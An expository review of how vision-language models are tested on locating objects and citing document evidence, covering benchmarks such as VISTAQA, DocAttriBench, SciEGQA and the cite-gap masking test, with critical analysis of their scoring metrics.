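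Similar evidence comes from a separate run in which the models answered a multiple-choice question about the target and gave its location in the same response. InternVL3-14B answered 58.7% of the questions correctly when its coordinates were correct and 55.5% when they were wrong, so its coordinates were a poor indication of whether it had found the object. The choice of a marked box was more informative, with 53.3% of answers correct when the choice was right and 42.3% when it was wrong. Some of the correct answers must have been guesses, because always giving the most common answer to each type of question would be right about a third of the time.

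These models also have trouble finding the object. When Mundra and colleagues drew a box on the target and removed the phrase, accuracy on the questions rose by 6 to 25.5 points, depending on the model, with the largest gains for the longest phrases. Hiding the surroundings had a similar effect. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 46.3% of the questions correctly with the whole scene in view and 65.5% with everything greyed out except a 512-by-512-pixel window around the target. The grey background also makes the target stand out, so the improvement isn't due only to the missing distractors.

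No model scored much above 65% even with the target marked, while people answered 89.3% of the questions about real photographs correctly without marking. In crowded scenes, a model can fail because it doesn't find the object, can't give its location, or misreads it after finding it. A single box-accuracy score combines the first two failures and leaves out the third.

### Quoting the evidence instead of drawing a box

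With documents, a model can also avoid coordinates by copying the words it relied on. *CiteVQA* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about long documents in which a model must put a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supports its answer. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B answers correctly, but the regions it cites are blank or cut off part of the evidence. Such results could mean that the model can't identify which part of the document its answer comes from.

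Liu, Zhang and Xiao tested this explanation in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Aalto University, July 2026). They gave six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters the same 719 questions about documents with a median length of 34 pages. In one condition, the models wrote coordinates. In the other, they copied short passages word for word, such as a sentence, a table row or a caption, and separate software located each quotation.

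That software first uses a layout parser to divide every page into blocks, each containing one paragraph, table, figure or caption. An embedding model then compares the picture of each block with the text of each quotation, much as CLIP compares an image with a caption. Hungarian matching pairs each quotation with a different block, and the outlines of the matched blocks become the model's cited regions.

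No model found more than 8.1% of the necessary evidence with coordinates, but the models found 25.9–46.9% of it with quotations. The share of correct answers without adequate evidence fell from 82–97% with coordinates to 39–65% with quotations. Answer quality hardly changed for five of the six models.

But the quotation condition used a parser and search software that the coordinate condition lacked, so Liu and colleagues ran several controls. They moved each predicted box to the block it overlapped most. They also ran the same search software with the question alone as the query, and then with the question plus the model's own answer. The table shows the percentage of evidence found across all 719 questions, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

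| Model | Coordinates | Boxes moved to blocks | Search: question | Search: question and answer | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

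Using the question as the search query found about a quarter of the evidence, with no input from the model. Quotations from Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B added another 13 to 19 points, which is good evidence that these models had located passages they couldn't draw boxes around. Gemma-3-12B's quotations were hardly better than the question alone.

A model's answer can be an excellent search term even if the model guessed it or remembered it from training, just as the word "blue" is enough to find a blue mug. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat searching with the question and answer as a second way to read out what the model knows about the location. A word-for-word quotation is stronger evidence, because the model has to have processed the passage to copy it. Quotations also reached 11.1 points of evidence that the question-and-answer search never found.

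Other details suggest that coordinates were a large part of the problem. Qwen3-VL-8B put a box on the correct page for 30.7% of the evidence, but its boxes reached an IoU of at least 0.1 for only 5.8%. Qwen3-VL-30B returned a usable box in just 33.1% of its responses. In most of the others, it answered the question and then described where the evidence was by page number, section title or table name. A person could have followed those directions, but the scoring gave no credit for them.

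Liu and colleagues cite published results in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found 68.9% of the evidence on *CiteVQA* by writing coordinates, so the weakness isn't inherent to the format. They conclude that the open models have not yet learned to box evidence on document pages.

Quoting has its own drawbacks. A chart without a caption contains little to quote. The software also finds a block for every quotation, so if a model invents a sentence, the reader sees a box around a real paragraph that resembles it. A model that quotes more passages is also more likely to include a correct one. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward for correct answers supported by relevant and complete evidence, which raised the share of evidence it found from 39.9% to 51.3%. But the trained model cited 4.6 regions per response instead of 2.1, and its advantage disappeared when they cut its citations to the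 original number.

### How closely people agree on a box

Scoring a model against one annotator's box assumes that another person would have drawn much the same box. This is usually a safe assumption for an object like a mug, but often not for evidence in a document. If the question is about last year's revenue, one annotator might outline a single row of a ten-row table, and another might outline the whole table. The IoU of their boxes is 0.1, even though they agree completely about the evidence.

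Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters in *ViDoRe V3*, a benchmark of 3,099 questions about 26,000 pages of business, government and technical documents. Seventy-six specialists marked the evidence, and some pages had two or three annotators working independently. The researchers merged each annotator's boxes on a page into one zone and compared the zones, which had an average IoU of 0.50. The annotators mostly agreed on the relevant content, but some drew tight boxes and others included the surrounding text.

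An average overlap of 0.50 is the same as the usual pass mark for a model's box, so many of one specialist's boxes would fail if another's were the answer key. An accuracy of 60% could be close to the human level on such a test but would be poor on RefCOCO.

Loison and colleagues allowed for disagreement between annotators by comparing a model's boxes with each annotator's separately and keeping the best score. They used F1, here a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives somewhat higher scores than IoU. Pairs of annotators averaged 0.60, while Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B reached 0.089 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.065, so human disagreement explains very little of the models' shortfall.

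On about 27% of the pages, people had marked evidence and the model drew no boxes, while both had marked something on only 16% to 17%, so imprecise boxes were not the main cause either. The models had to insert boxes into their answers as they wrote, and they may have left out evidence that they would have located if asked directly.

### What a grounding test needs

A test based on the kitchen photograph could guard against most of these problems. The picture would need a second blue mug, so that recognising a blue mug isn't enough. The phrase would contain only the details needed to distinguish the target. The tester can check this by deleting each detail in turn and asking people whether they can still tell which mug is meant. Replacing the phrase with "the one" gives the score a model can reach without those details, which is a better baseline than zero.

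Some items should have a phrase that fits nothing in the image, such as "the mug with the broken handle" when both mugs have intact handles. The instructions must say that "none" is a possible answer, or the test measures whether the model obeys the request for a box. These items also need a separate score. Otherwise, good results on the other items can mask a model's failure to ever answer "none", and a model that answers "none" too readily can look cautious.

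Each model should give its answer in at least two formats, for example by writing coordinates and by choosing among numbered boxes. The boxes should cover every mug, and preferably the other objects too, so that both formats offer about the same number of options. If a model chooses the right box but writes the wrong coordinates, the tester knows it can identify the mug. If it fails in both formats, the difficulty probably lies in the phrase or the picture. In a document, a quotation can serve as the second format.

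People who did not write the items should then take the same test. The annotators of Ref-Adv first looked for each target on their own, but they saw the correct box before deciding whether to keep the item. Their agreement shows that the phrases make sense once the answer is known, but it does not measure how well people find the targets without it. Mundra and colleagues recruited six people who had not worked on the benchmark, but published human scores only for answering questions and counting objects, not for locating them. For evidence in documents, the human result should also set the pass mark, because a fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject many boxes that a second specialist would draw.

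## Scoring an answer together with its evidence

Someone who relies on a model's answers needs the answer and the evidence to be right about the same question. Two separate averages don't show how often that happens. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and marks the right region for 60. If these are the same 60 questions, both are right 60% of the time. But all 40 wrong answers could fall on questions where the region is right, which would leave only 20 questions with both right. If the two were unrelated, the expected figure would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. In general, the share with both right can lie anywhere between these limits:

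lowest possible share = answers right + regions right − 100% (or zero, if this is negative)

highest possible share = the smaller of the two averages

The right evidence could be marked for as few as 20 of the 60 correct answers, or as many as all 60.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the question is what colour the chipped mug is, and the mug is blue. The model has to answer and mark its evidence.

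| Answer | Region | Example | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | "Blue", marks the blue mug | The model found the mug and saw its colour, or it guessed "blue" and then marked a blue mug |
| Right | Wrong | "Blue", marks the saucer | It took the colour from the saucer, guessed, or knew where the mug was but couldn't mark it |
| Wrong | Right | "Green", marks the blue mug | It found the mug and misread it |
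| Wrong | Wrong | "Red", marks the red mug | It chose the distractor and described that correctly, or it failed at both tasks |

*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the two mixed outcomes. Several models correctly answered that some stained-glass windows were circular but marked irrelevant parts of the picture, an error that a test of answers alone would miss. In another image, a blue vehicle was ahead of a truck. Models outlined the vehicle accurately but answered that it was to the right of the truck, which a test of regions alone would miss. This second error fits Mundra and colleagues' finding that, in crowded scenes, models often misread an object even when it was marked for them.

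### VISTAQA and the GROVE score

The VISTAQA benchmark, published in May 2026, has 1,157 questions about indoor and outdoor photographs, driving scenes, robots handling objects, scientific illustrations and geometric diagrams. Models have to identify things, describe their attributes, read text, judge positions, count or compare. People selected, corrected or replaced questions generated by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each item has a reference answer and a mask for every object needed to reach it, and one item has 57 masks. For 314 of the questions (27%), the picture contains no valid evidence, for example because the object isn't there. The model should then point this out and return no mask.

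A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). Its verdicts on 250 answers agreed well with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For the masks, Hungarian matching pairs the model's masks with the reference masks:

mask score = total IoU of the matched pairs ÷ number of masks in the larger set

If a model outlines the chipped mug with an IoU of 0.9 but also outlines the red mug, its mask score is 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.45. On items without evidence, the mask score is 1 if the model returns no mask and 0 if it returns any.

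GROVE raises any score below 0.1 to 0.1, then takes the geometric mean of the two scores for each item. The benchmark result is the average of these means over all items.

GROVE = √(max(answer score, 0.1) × max(mask score, 0.1))

A right answer with a mask score of 0.15 gets √(1 × 0.15) = 0.39. A wrong answer with a mask score of 0.8 gets √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.28. Ordinary averages would give 0.58 and 0.40, so GROVE gives lower scores to items where only one part is good.

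The table shows results, multiplied by 100, for seven of the 14 systems. In the first five, the language model writes a phrase and the segmentation model SAM 3 draws the masks. The last two are trained to produce their own masks.

| System | Correct answers | Mask score | GROVE | GROVE with a floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking with SAM 3 | 61.0 | 42.0 | 45.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with SAM 3 | 53.2 | 39.9 | 43.3 | 34.1 |
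| Qwen3-VL-32B with SAM 3 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 42.7 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with SAM 3 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 3 with SAM 3 | 62.3 | 35.0 | 39.6 | 25.5 |
| VRT-RL | 36.3 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 17.9 |
| UGround-7B | 1.0 | 7.2 | 11.8 | 2.1 |

Gemini 3 (apparently the Flash version) correctly answered 70.3% of items with evidence, more than any other system, but had the lowest GROVE score of the five pipelines that use SAM 3. Its mask score was only 13.8 on items with evidence, compared with 92.0 on items without it. This pattern suggests that its pipeline often returned no mask, whether or not there was something to mark.

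An empty mask earns full marks on items without evidence, even if the model did not detect that anything was missing. The published averages imply that Gemini 3 got both the answer and the mask right on 37% of these items, and returned no mask but answered wrongly on another 55%. Qwen3-VL-4B had a lower mask score on them (70.7) but got both right on 50%. Across all 14 systems, both were right in 14.7% of cases, and the mask was correctly empty but the answer was wrong in 21.8%.

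The floor of 0.1 keeps one failure from reducing an item's score to zero, but it also raises every score. A system that failed completely on every item would get 10, so UGround's 11.8 is close to the minimum. A system that answered everything correctly but marked no useful evidence would get 31.6 on the items with evidence. Lowering the floor to 0.01 leaves the order of the systems unchanged but reduces GPT-5.4 Thinking's score by about 10 points and Gemini 3's by about 14. The ranking is therefore more meaningful than the scores themselves, and a GROVE score of 45.5 doesn't mean that 45.5% of the responses had both the right answer and the right evidence.

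Weak masks and wrong answers account for most of the distance between the low scores and 100. GPT-5.4 Thinking answered 61% of items correctly and had an average mask score of 42, so it could not have scored above about 55 even if all its good masks had been on items it answered correctly. Nasr Azadani and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that correct answers and accurate masks often fall on different items, but that is only part of the reason.

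Errors by SAM 3 may account for some of the weak masks. When Nasr Azadani and colleagues built the benchmark, they found that SAM 3 often failed to isolate a particular object from a text prompt, so people had to draw or correct many reference masks. The pipelines use SAM 3 for the same task without human correction. If a model writes "the mug with the chipped rim" and SAM 3 outlines both mugs, the mask score is roughly halved, although the model chose the right object. But SAM 3 also helped to produce the reference masks for three of the six kinds of image, so its outlines may match them better than another segmenter's would. Comparisons among the five pipelines are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them and models that draw their own masks.

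### Answers and evidence in documents

In DocAttriBench, the September 2026 benchmark, a model answers a question about a page and draws a box around the supporting element. De Grandis and colleagues use a simpler joint score, counting an item as correct only if the answer score and the box score both exceed 0.5. The test set has 10,535 questions from seven existing collections.

Few of these collections had reliable boxes, so the researchers had a model choose the evidence. A layout program divided each page into elements such as paragraphs, tables and pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then calculated how probable the known answer was with the whole page visible and with each element covered in turn. The element that lowered the probability most became the evidence region, if the drop was large enough and clearly exceeded the second largest. In a check against human annotators, more than 95% of the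 choices were correct for some of the collections. For InternVL2.5-8B, which had no part in choosing the regions, covering them reduced the log-probability of its answers four times as much as covering a random area of the same size.

The best general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 64% for answers and 40% for boxes across the seven collections, and got both right on 26% of items. If the two were unrelated, the expected rate would also be 26% (0.64 × 0.40), and the same calculation comes within about two points of the reported figure in every collection. The comparison is approximate because answers with several parts can earn partial credit, but the model seems to have been about as likely to answer correctly whether or not its box was correct.

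*SciEGQA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures whether the regions a model marks as evidence contain enough information to answer the question. The benchmark has 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers, and a later revision added results for 2026 models. Annotators boxed every self-contained paragraph, figure, table and equation before anyone wrote a question, so they could not fit the boxes to a particular answer. The model under test receives the pages that contain the evidence and draws its own boxes. A fixed model, Qwen3.5-27B, then answers from the cropped regions alone. In a separate run, each tested model answers the questions from the full pages.

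| Model that draws the boxes | Average IoU (%) | Qwen3.5-27B's answers from the crops (%) | The model's own answers from full pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 36.0 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.9 | 50.2 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.6 | 41.2 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 68.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 80.0 |

With the annotators' regions, Qwen3.5-27B answered 77.0% of the questions correctly, about 26 points more than with the best boxes in the table. Kimi K2.5 itself answered 80.0% of the questions correctly, but its crops led to a correct answer only 7.5% of the time. A reader who looked only at the regions it marked usually could not have confirmed its answer.

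A box can also be useful without closely matching the annotators' box. GPT-5.2's boxes reached an average IoU of 0.5 on only 18.6% of the items, yet Qwen3.5-27B answered 41.2% correctly from the crops. A few of these answers may have been guesses, but many of the boxes must have contained the relevant figure or sentence with too much or too little of its surroundings.

### Locating errors in a caption

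*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) applies a similar test to descriptions. The model gets an image and a sentence about it, and has to say what is wrong and where. If the sentence says the red mug is chipped, the model should explain that the chip is on the blue one and draw a box around the relevant part of the image. The test set, published in June 2026, has 5,606 sentences and 2,569 images. The mismatches come from captioning models and image generators, so they are mistakes that such systems make.

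GPT-5 graded the explanations on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. GPT-5's own explanations averaged 70, but its boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 on 17.4% of items and at least 0.3 on 34.1%. Qwen3-VL-30B scored lower for explanations (62) and higher for boxes at the 0.5 threshold (22.8%). GPT-5 may have graded its own explanations generously. Its boxes were typically about the right size, so its main difficulty was placing them.

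Gao and colleagues report these two averages but no joint score, so their results don't show whether GPT-5's accurate boxes came with its good explanations. More than four in five of its explanations, though, had no accurate box.

Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026), in *VISEXMEM*, build regions into a description score. Their metric, published in October 2026, uses a specially trained version of Qwen3.5 to split a caption into short claims, such as "there is a mug on the shelf" and "the mug on the shelf is red". The object detector Grounding DINO finds a region for each claim. The Qwen model then examines that region together with the whole image and assigns log-probabilities to "yes" and "no":

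claim score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(log-probability of "yes" − log-probability of "no"))

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the claim gets 0.5. The caption's score is the average of its claims' scores. If a caption swaps the colours of two mugs, a user can see which claims scored badly and which part of the picture each one concerned. But averaging can hide a mistake, since a caption with nine well-supported claims and one false one may score about 0.9.

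On Winoground, the test with reordered captions, the 9-billion-parameter version got 68.9% of the items right, compared with 46.0% for VQAScore. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.5% when it judged each caption as a whole and 80.0% when it was told to split the caption into claims first. It received no boxes in either case, so much of the benefit probably comes from checking claims separately. People rated VisExMEM's explanations almost as useful as GPT-5.6 Sol's (4.75 and 4.85 out of 5). They found unsupported content in 10.3% of VisExMEM's explanations and 8.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

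### Whether locating and answering improve together

Training a model to locate objects could make it describe them more accurately, since a model that has to point to a mug might be less likely to invent one. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested this in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* by training otherwise identical models with and without grounding tasks. The tasks were to match referring expressions with boxes and to write captions that include a box for each object. The models used Vicuna, Llama-3 or Phi-3 language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters.

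The researchers measured the share of objects mentioned in a caption that weren't in the picture. On photographs from a collection outside the training data, training on both grounding tasks changed this share from 12.4% to 12.6% for Vicuna, from 13.0% to 12.3% for Phi-3 and from 14.5% to 12.5% for Llama-3. A second measure, in which another model checks each stated fact, changed by less than 1.5 points in either direction. The models did learn to locate objects. Adding captions with boxes to the referring expressions raised Vicuna's accuracy on RefCOCO from 62% to 74%, but left its rate of invented objects almost unchanged.

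Requiring the models to include bounding boxes in their captions reduced invented objects by up to 2.4 points on the same photographs, but the captions also mentioned fewer objects. One model invented a woman in a painting and drew a box for her. Geigle and colleagues had a small training budget and acknowledge that more grounding data might produce a benefit.

Training on masks can even coincide with worse answers. *PixFoundation* (Siam, 2025) added masks to 300 difficult questions about visual details to create a test called PixMMVP. Of the models trained to draw masks, GLaMM had the highest average IoU (47.4%) but answered fewer than 3% of the questions correctly. Cambrian-1, a multimodal model without mask training, answered 52.0% correctly. GLaMM and a similar model, LISA, often returned a mask and no answer, so their training may have changed how they respond without harming their visual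 ability. The models also differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than comparing the same model before and after mask training.

De Grandis and colleagues provide such a comparison. They trained three models on 285,000 questions about documents, with their answers and evidence boxes. The table shows averages, in per cent, over the seven test collections before and after this training.

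| Model | Answers | Boxes | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58 → 61 | 10 → 59 | 3 → 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60 → 59 | 15 → 66 | 8 → 37 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59 → 56 | 9 → 64 | 6 → 33 |

The box scores rose by about 50 to 55 points, while the answer scores changed by about three points at most and sometimes fell, so nearly all of the gain in the joint score came from the boxes. A model can go from 8% to 37% on a joint score without answering any more questions correctly.

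The results from GAVEL are similar. Training on about 35,000 annotated pairs raised a model's box accuracy from 12.1% to 30.2%, but its explanation score only from 54 to 58. In SciEGQA, training raised both Qwen3-VL-8B's average IoU, from 21.4% to 38.7%, and its answer accuracy on full pages, from 60.5% to 69.4%. But Yu and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each task, so the better answers can't be due to practice at drawing boxes.

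VisExMEM offers some evidence that a different kind of training helps. Roy and colleagues trained one version of their metric only to give correct verdicts on claims. They trained a second version so that its verdicts also had to depend more on the located region than on a random one. Averaged over five benchmarks, the second version scored 73.4 compared with 70.4 for the first at 9 billion parameters, and 68.3 compared with 65.0 at 4 billion. Half of the larger model's gain came from a single benchmark, and the models judged captions rather than writing them. Still, training a model to rely on a region may improve its judgement in a way that training it to report the region does not.

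### What a matching region leaves open

Even when the answer and the region are both right, the model may have produced the answer first and then found a region to fit it. On DocAttriBench, Qwen3-VL-8B's average box score for locating the evidence rose from 21 when it had only the question to 29 when it also had the correct answer.

In the VISTAQA pipelines, SAM 3 draws the mask separately, from a phrase the language model wrote, so the mask cannot have contributed to the answer. The mask shows which object the phrase refers to, but the language model may have based its answer on something else.

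DocAttriBench comes closer to testing dependence, because its evidence regions are the ones that affected the probability of the answer. But that effect was measured on the model used to select the regions, and a different model might get the same answer from a heading, a caption or its training data. To find out whether a particular model needed the region it cites, a tester has to hide that region and ask the same model again.

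## Testing whether an answer depends on the region it cites

To find out whether a model needed the region it cited, a tester asks it the same question three times: with the original picture, with the cited region blacked out, and with a randomly placed box of the same size blacked out.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, who introduced this test in November 2026, summarise the results over many questions as the cite gap. It counts only the questions that the model answered correctly the first time:

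cite gap = share of correct answers lost with the cited region hidden − share lost with an equal area hidden elsewhere

Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly. Hiding the cited regions makes 30 of those answers wrong (15%), and hiding equal areas elsewhere makes 10 wrong (5%), so the cite gap is 10 percentage points. Whatever control the tester chooses, the cited regions can't account for more than 15% of the correct answers.

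The test uses regions from the model's own output, so it works on images and videos that nobody has annotated. But it doesn't show whether the model cited the right region. A model that takes the chipped mug's colour from a blue saucer, and draws its box around the saucer, would also stop giving its answer when the tester hides the region inside the box.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Covering the mug tests whether it is necessary for the answer, and covering everything else tests whether it is sufficient. A region may meet only one of these conditions. The chipped mug is necessary for judging whether it is taller than the red one, but it is not sufficient because the red mug must also be visible. If a window reflects the chipped mug clearly enough to show its colour, the mug is sufficient for a question about its colour but not necessary, because the reflection also shows it.

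DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned both ideas into scores for text, where the evidence is a set of words or sentences called a rationale. The scores use the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability with the rationale removed

sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with the rationale alone

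If a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 with the whole photograph, 0.3 with the mug covered and 0.85 with only the mug visible, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05. Despite its name, the sufficiency score should be low, because a low score means that the probability fell little when the model had only the rationale.

DeYoung and colleagues used these scores to compare ways of picking out the words that a classifier of film reviews relied on. One method used the classifier's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. Another method, LIME, repeatedly alters the text and estimates each word's importance from the changes in the prediction. The attention weights agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect). But removing LIME's words lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of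 0.19, compared with 0.13 for the attention method's words and 0.06 for random words. LIME has an advantage on this test because it chooses words by a similar procedure, but the words that better matched people's choices were still not the ones that affected the prediction most.

A large drop doesn't always mean that the removed words mattered. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a component that detected whether words were missing from the text. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the classifier's performance on complete texts. The cite gap offers some protection against this, since the photograph contains a black box in both the second and the third run.

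The cite gap measures whether an answer depends on the cited region, but Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy did not test whether the region alone is enough to produce the answer. Yu and colleagues came closer to testing this by having one fixed model answer questions about scientific papers from cropped regions alone. For most of the models they compared, however, this showed what a different model could do with the regions.

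### Cited boxes in synthetic and real videos

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, to cite evidence for their answers about videos. Each model sees 16 frames from a video and, before answering, writes a chain of steps, each with a sub-question, its answer, a time span and a box.

The videos came from CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated scenes in which simple objects collide, and NExT-QA, a collection of real videos. In one CLEVRER example, the model had to say whether a red cube hitting a rubber sphere caused the sphere to hit a green cube. Its answer changed when the researchers hid the boxes it had cited, but not when they hid boxes elsewhere. In a NExT-QA example, the model had to say what a baby does as a dog walks away. It correctly boxed the baby, but its answer stayed the same whether the researchers hid the boxes it had cited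 or boxes elsewhere.

The table shows the combined results for several versions of the models, which differ in their training. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Videos | Hidden region | Correct answers lost (%) | Lost under the control (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | Boxes the model cited | 9.7 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| CLEVRER | Annotated evidence boxes | 14.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| CLEVRER | Annotated decisive objects, in every frame | 56.3 | 6.7 | 49.5 |
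| NExT-QA | Boxes the model cited | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| NExT-QA | Things the model named, in every frame | 10.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

On CLEVRER, hiding the cited boxes removed about twice as many correct answers as hiding boxes elsewhere. On NExT-QA, the location of the black boxes made almost no difference. The contrast also appeared within a single model, which had a cite gap of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA.

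A grounding test would not have revealed this. On NExT-QA, 60% to 62% of the cited boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 with an object detector's box for the thing named, compared with 17% to 19% of random boxes of the same size. This check is lenient because a detector of the same family produced the training boxes. One of the researchers judged only 52% of a sample of cited boxes to be on the right thing. But badly placed boxes don't explain the small gap, which was at most 1.1 points even where every box matched the detector's.

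The models did use the videos, since blacking out every frame made 29% of their correct NExT-QA answers wrong. Among those answers, hiding the cited boxes changed 4.5% and the control changed 3.9%.

All the NExT-QA figures are low because of the question format. Each question has five options, and the model answers yes or no to each one separately. Four of the five are wrong, and hiding a region with a black box seldom changes a correct "no". On the correct options alone, hiding the cited boxes changed 3.6% of the answers, and the control changed 2.9%.

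The positive gap on CLEVRER might only mean that objects matter more than bare floor, because the scenes are sparse and a random control box often covers nothing else. To check this, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy looked at cases where the control box had landed on another object. Four of the five models still had gaps of 3.4 to 8.3 points. The fifth model's gap shrank to 0.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. That model had learned to cite from NExT-QA alone, and only 15% of its CLEVRER boxes were on the object it named.

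The size of the gap also depends on how much black boxes disrupt a model's answers in general. Reinforcement learning reduced one model's cite gap on CLEVRER from 8.9 to 4.2 points, but its losses under the control also fell by half. The model still lost about twice as many answers when the cited boxes were hidden as it did under the control, so the smaller gap does not show that it relied less on the cited evidence. The two loss rates are more informative than the gap alone.

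### What a small gap can mean

A model with a small cite gap may not have used the cited box, or it may have used the box but found the same information elsewhere once the box was hidden. The second explanation is plausible for NExT-QA, where a citation usually covers two of the 16 frames but the thing it names is visible in 14 of them on average, so it usually remains visible in other frames after the cited boxes are hidden.

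The entity-track test deals with this by hiding the thing the model named, not only the boxes it cited. A detector finds the thing in all 16 frames, and the tester blacks it out everywhere, along with the cited boxes. The control blacks out boxes of the same sizes elsewhere in the same frames. The two models tested this way lost 10.2% of their correct answers when the named things were hidden, compared with 5.5% in the control. On correct options alone, the losses were 18.0% and 7.6%. The answers therefore depended more on the things the models named than on other parts of the videos, although they barely depended on the cited boxes.

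The result doesn't establish which explanation of the small cite gap is right. After the researchers hid the cited boxes, the models wrote new chains that usually pointed to another place in the same frame, as they would if they had looked for the evidence elsewhere. But the citations were unstable even when the black box was at a random place, where the models repeated their original boxes in only 52% to 55% of steps. If the gap were small only because the named thing also appears in other frames, it should grow when a citation covers more of the frames that show the thing. Only one of five models showed this clearly.

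Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy think the small gap is to be expected from how the training labels were made. The CLEVRER labels came from the programs that define its questions, so each box marked something needed to work out the answer. NExT-QA has no such programs, so a larger model that had been told the correct answer wrote a few observations about the video, and a detector added the boxes. The same observations accompanied both a correct option, labelled "yes", and a wrong one, labelled "no", so the boxes did not indicate which label was correct. In a check of 100 of these chains, 92 only located and described things, with no step about causes.

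The two collections therefore differ in how often the evidence is repeated, how much of it a citation covers, and what a model learns from the labels. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers suggest training on CLEVRER with the weaker kind of label and on NExT-QA with citations that follow an object through the whole video. They also caution that their NExT-QA results come from one base model, and that they did not test any publicly released model that cites video regions.

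### Training models to look at the right place

Researchers had already found that teaching a model where to look can improve its answers for a reason unrelated to where it looks. Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained visual question answering models to make their answers most sensitive to the image regions people considered relevant. Both greatly improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a benchmark whose common answers differ between the training and test questions, so a model that has learned to answer "white" to any question about a mug does badly on it.

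Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test questions. The same model without either method scored 40.1%.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |

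Irrelevant and random regions worked as well as relevant ones, so the improvement can't have come from using the right region. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training weakened the models' bias toward common answers. With HINT, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. They obtained almost the same benefit without any regions by training the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on a small sample of questions, which raised test accuracy to 48.9%. On a benchmark where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

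Models trained with the relevant regions did base their correct answers on a relevant region more often than the other versions did, but HINT still did so for only about 30% of its correct answers. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, later defended this kind of training. The models they studied received a processed version of the image that often lacked the object the annotations referred to, so training could direct a model to evidence that wasn't there. The methods worked much better once the researchers corrected for this.

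A higher score after such training is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the right objects. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) proposed a direct measure called FPVG, which tests whether the relevant objects are both sufficient and necessary for the model's answer. The model answers each question when given all the objects in the image, only the relevant ones, and only the irrelevant ones. It passes if its original answer stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones.

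Both conditions have to hold for the same question, because a model that ignores the image would give the same answer in all three runs and so always meet the sufficiency condition. The main models passed on 22.6% to 36.2% of questions. OSCAR+, the most accurate, answered 70% of the FPVG questions correctly but failed the test on most of those. Models were also more accurate on the questions they passed, especially when the common answers had changed. On such questions, one model gave 77 correct answers for every 100 wrong ones when it passed and 43 when it failed.

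Some of the failures are probably guesses that happened to match the original answer. OSCAR+ still answered half of the questions correctly when given only the irrelevant objects, and a model that uses the right object to answer "yes" fails the test if it then guesses "yes" without that object. FPVG also relies on annotations of which objects are relevant, and these were generated automatically for these questions. It therefore measures whether a model depends on the annotated objects, which may differ from the ones the model would cite.

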